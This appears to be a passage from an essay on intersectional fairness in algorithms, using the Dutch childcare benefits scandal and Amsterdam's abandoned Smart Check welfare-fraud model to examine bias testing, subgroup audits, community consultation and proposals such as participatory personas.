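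The term "subgroup fairness" describes what a researcher tested without implying an analysis of racism or sexism that the paper does not contain. But computer scientists who adopt it might feel free to ignore the older literature. Gasdaglis and Madva retell a story from Collins about Afro-Brazilian activists who thought intersectionality had "nothing to do with" them, although Collins considered their work intersectional. Without the shared word, the activists could have missed both useful ideas and allies. Many computer scientists, by contrast, already use the word without the ideas. They could call their measure subgroup fairness and still cite Crenshaw and Collins for the questions it leaves open.

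## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands and fairness beyond the model

Kong wants developers to ask what a model is for before they equalise its errors. Dutch officials have had to consider both a model's purpose and its errors while using algorithms to look for benefits fraud. As a national scandal over childcare benefits unfolded, Amsterdam set out to build a fairer model. The city tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it.

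### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. It used a model to give applications a risk score, and staff checked the riskiest ones by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the national data protection authority later found that the tax authority had discriminated on that ground. Removing nationality would not have solved the problem, because a 2022 analysis found that another indicator, labelled "age-BSN" after the Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The applicants checked by hand were often single, on a low income and without Dutch nationality. Poorer families receive larger allowances, so they had more to repay if the tax authority accused them of fraud.

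The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

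Official figures describe the victims mostly one attribute at a time. The justice inspectorate, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid (2022), reported that 5,105 of 10,265 affected families, about half, were single-parent families. In answers to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, the government acknowledged that the scandal had hit many single-parent, migrant and low-income families. A separate question in the Tweede Kamer (2022) cited national statistics showing that 70% of victims had a migration background. If both percentages describe the same families, the published totals show only that between 20% and 50% of them were single-parent families with a migration background.

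These shares also do not show how likely each group was to face an accusation, since some groups claim the allowance more often. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, therefore examined whether the authority selected people of foreign origin for checks more often than people of Dutch origin. It concluded that the authority's methods affected people of foreign origin "considerably more often". That was enough to presume indirect discrimination, so the authority has to disprove it when someone brings an individual complaint.

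Publicly funded research in the 1970s associated Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and reliance on welfare, according to *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). The paper draws on the historian Chelsea Schields, who argues that Dutch institutions came to treat family form as a sign of racial difference. If she is right, suspicion of single mothers was already partly about race.

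Van Schie and colleagues apply this history to a fraud model that Rotterdam used from 2018 to 2021. Its 315 variables included language courses, neighbourhood and past partners. Journalists tested it with invented profiles and found that it rated a non-Dutch mother struggling for money among the highest risks. Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have foreseen this by reading the list of variables with Dutch welfare history in mind. The list should have raised suspicion, but it does not show how much weight the model gave each variable, and the argument came after the journalists had published their result.

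### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with serious errors and save €2.4 million a year.

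Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so its training data covered only applicants whom a caseworker had suspected. Investigators also decided which applications counted as real problems, and the city admitted that this labelling was partly subjective.

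Amsterdam tested for bias by gender, age, nationality and country of birth, but not by parenthood, as a spokesperson later confirmed. The city also ran tests that journalists had designed for Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. These covered eight groupings: gender, three age limits (under 30, under 40 and under 50), Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, full-time parenthood and part-time parenthood. None of the groupings combined two attributes, and the city's public descriptions of the model report no results for combinations either.

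The city had to choose what to equalise as well. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures of the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
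| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The gap was four percentage points on that measure, but 18 points among people who had given no cause for investigation. The gaps differ because investigators judged that a larger share of the non-Dutch applications needed a closer look, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If investigators were too quick to find fault with migrants' applications, the city's measure would have understated the harm.

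### One correction and a live test

In May 2022 the city's analysts found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The analysts had also checked the caseworkers, which few developers do, and found that caseworkers, unlike the model, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

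The team corrected for nationality only. In the training data, it gave less weight to problem applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more weight to their sound ones, and did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. The extra risk for men remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, much as in the experiments on repairing one attribute at a time. The difference between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Fairness measures often conflict, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

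The city then scored nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot in mid-2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. Applicants with children also did worse. The model flagged more people for investigation than before and was hardly better at finding applications with real problems. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cutoff would have reduced flags, but the low cutoff does not explain why the bias changed direction.

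The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It says the model appeared to be better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Both accounts are open to doubt, because Lighthouse Reports relied on totals that the city had calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. "Inconclusive" may be a fair word for the gender gap. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 9% of the men and 11% of the women. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance almost one time in five if the true rates were equal.

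The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. The entry still contains an older claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What a fuller subgroup audit could have caught

Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while the model still treated migrant women unfairly. If the city fixed that, he added, migrant women in certain postcodes might still do worse, and so on.

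The city could have checked the first of these possibilities. It had already run the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts had re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. With those records, an analyst could have calculated a rate for migrant women as easily as for women or for migrants. Lighthouse Reports could not, because data protection law kept it from seeing individual records and it received totals only for single attributes. An outside auditor who receives only totals has to request every combination of attributes in advance.

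Testing for parenthood would have been even simpler, and would have shown that the correction was making things worse for full-time parents. After the childcare scandal, the city had good reason to include parents, especially single parents.

The pilot had too few applicants for the audit to compare much smaller groups reliably. An even split of the 1,600 applicants between Dutch and non-Dutch men and women would have put 400 in each group, giving a wrongful-flag rate of 10% a margin of error of about three percentage points. Adding parenthood and four age bands would have made 32 groups averaging 50 applicants, with about five wrongful flags each at the same rate.

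The categories would also have failed to identify some people with a migration background. Many victims of the childcare scandal were Dutch citizens with such a background. A Dutch citizen born in the Netherlands to Surinamese parents would count as Dutch in tests by nationality and by country of birth. A subgroup test on old applications, however detailed, could not have guaranteed the same results in the pilot, where even the simple differences by gender and nationality reversed.

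### Whether the system should exist

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had objections to Smart Check that went beyond its error rates. It first heard about the system in late 2021, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. The council considered the use of year of birth as a sign of risk discriminatory, and it objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. It also thought the intrusion was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

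A hypothetical example gives the last point some support. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants have committed fraud, and a model catches 24 of them and wrongly flags only 5% of the other 970. It would send about two innocent people to investigators for every guilty one. City officials could reply that they were looking for serious errors as well as fraud, and that caseworkers already investigated more innocent people than guilty ones.

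The city removed age and some other variables and continued with the project. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the journalists. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the group was too emotional ever to agree. Elected city councillors had even less influence than the Participation Council because they learned of the project only in the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

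In November 2023 de Zwart publicly recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because he could not be certain of preventing discrimination. De Koning had wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

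When the city ended Smart Check, screening went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described this to the Pulitzer Center journalists as "a bit like no decision". He has a point, since de Zwart's worry about hidden combinations applies to caseworkers too, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. But the city could test caseworkers' decisions by subgroup and retrain them whether or not it used an algorithm.

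Dutch organisations disagree about when governments may profile welfare recipients. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that advises ministries, would allow it under strict conditions and without protected characteristics. Amnesty International (2023) asked the government for a compulsory human rights test and a ban on using ethnicity or nationality in risk profiles. Smart Check would have complied with that ban because nationality was never an input, but it still showed bias by nationality. The city also carried out a human rights assessment, so a compulsory test would have changed the outcome only if someone had been willing to reject the project. The computer scientist Hilde Weerts said in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that whether governments should stop using fraud algorithms altogether is "a difficult question". She suggested that it might be better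 to prevent fraud in the first place.

De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such an algorithm would come close to what Kong calls strong fairness, though it would still need to be tested on subgroups.

### Three proposals for a broader practice

Vethman and colleagues collected advice for AI developers who want to take intersectionality beyond fairness metrics. They found 268 papers that mentioned it at two conferences on AI ethics and kept the 63 that dealt with themes such as power and social context. From these they extracted 206 recommendations and sorted them into five themes:

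- working in interdisciplinary teams
- reflecting on one's own social position
- approaching communities and sharing ownership with them
- engaging with power and social context
- questioning how data and metrics frame the problem

Vethman and colleagues then discussed the recommendations with 27 people, including data scientists, managers and human rights lawyers, at a workshop hosted by a Dutch research institute. The participants named barriers such as optimism about technology and a fear of not knowing enough. They thought the recommendations would help them explain to colleagues why intersectionality matters. The workshop tested whether professionals found the advice usable. Vethman and colleagues had not invited the participants as members of the communities with whom developers are supposed to share ownership.

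Amsterdam could claim to have followed much of this advice, since it consulted lawyers, academics and welfare recipients and examined its data for bias. It clearly fell short on shared ownership. If the Participation Council had been able to veto the project, Smart Check would have ended in March 2022, two months before the first bias results and more than a year before the pilot. Considering the theme of data and metrics might also have led the team to ask whose judgements had produced the training labels.

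Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, propose ten desiderata for what they call substantive intersectional fairness. They ask developers to reconsider whether a system is neutral, how it uses protected attributes, whether it includes people who are marginalised in several ways, and how it could do more good, but they leave open how to put each desideratum into practice. They also accept that the right answer is sometimes "principled non-deployment", a reasoned decision not to use a system.

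One of the criticisms they gather, that equal error rates can hide unequal consequences, applies to Amsterdam. A refused loan, for example, can be an inconvenience for one applicant and a disaster for another. The city's measure counted every needless investigation as the same burden, but a delayed payment may do far more damage to a single mother with no savings than to someone whose family can help. Equal rates of wrongful flags would therefore not have meant equal harm. Considering non-deployment at the outset would also have obliged officials to decide what evidence would make them stop. Instead, they had to decide this after they had run the pilot and spent the money.

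In *Challenging “Subgroup Fairness”*, Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten propose that developers use personas, detailed portraits of invented people. Designers of websites and other products already work with them. The authors quote the example of "Lea", an ambitious woman in the technology industry who has two children and a husband who works part-time. They want the people affected by a system to help write its personas, and developers to use these at every stage from design to monitoring.

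In Amsterdam, welfare recipients might have described a mother who left a violent partner and stayed with one relative after another. The team could then have asked how the number of addresses on file would affect her score. The journalists similarly built a hypothetical applicant to explore the model, and the invented profiles in Rotterdam pointed to struggling migrant mothers. A persona can show how a model treats someone in particular circumstances, including ones that no protected attribute records. But it cannot show how many real applicants are in that position, so the city would have needed subgroup rates as well.

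No one has shown that any of these proposals improves outcomes for the people a model affects. Vethman and colleagues asked professionals for their opinions, Mirsch and colleagues made a conceptual argument, and Decker and colleagues described an idea they had not yet tried. Amsterdam's consultation led the city to remove variables that recipients thought discriminatory, and the pilot still showed bias. This is weak evidence either way, because nobody tested what would have happened if the variables had stayed.

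### Vagueness, cost and representation

Such proposals can be criticized as vague. An outsider can check an impact ratio by recalculating it, but would find it hard to dispute a team's report that it has reflected on power, even if the team changed nothing. Mirsch and colleagues deliberately leave their desiderata open because contexts differ. A city could make them more concrete by publishing, before it builds a model, whom it will consult, which objections from those people would stop the project, and who will make that decision.

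Decker and colleagues acknowledge that participatory personas take a lot of time and money, and that a carelessly made persona can reproduce a stereotype. A small town could not repeat Amsterdam's process for every piece of software, but it could reserve the expensive methods for systems that can lead to investigations of people. Early consultation may be cheap compared with the half a million euros spent on Amsterdam's abandoned model. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled discussing with a colleague whether that money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

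It is also unclear who can speak for a community. The Participation Council had at most 15 members, some of them advocates, while about 35,000 people in Amsterdam received welfare at the end of 2024. Smart Check screened applicants, many of whom would never have met a council member. Some applicants might have accepted a model that actually reduced needless investigations. But the council's members knew what an investigation is like, and their warning about discrimination proved better founded than the city's confidence.

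The city decides who sits on such a body. In early 2024 it repealed the ordinance establishing the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), though the timing alone does not show that the repeal was connected to Smart Check. The successor council's rules (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) bar former members of the old council, which excludes the people with the most experience of challenging an algorithm. That October, the amendment *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) reserved at least six of up to twelve seats for clients or representatives of their organisations. This strengthens recipients' place in the discussion, but the new council, like the old one, can only advise.
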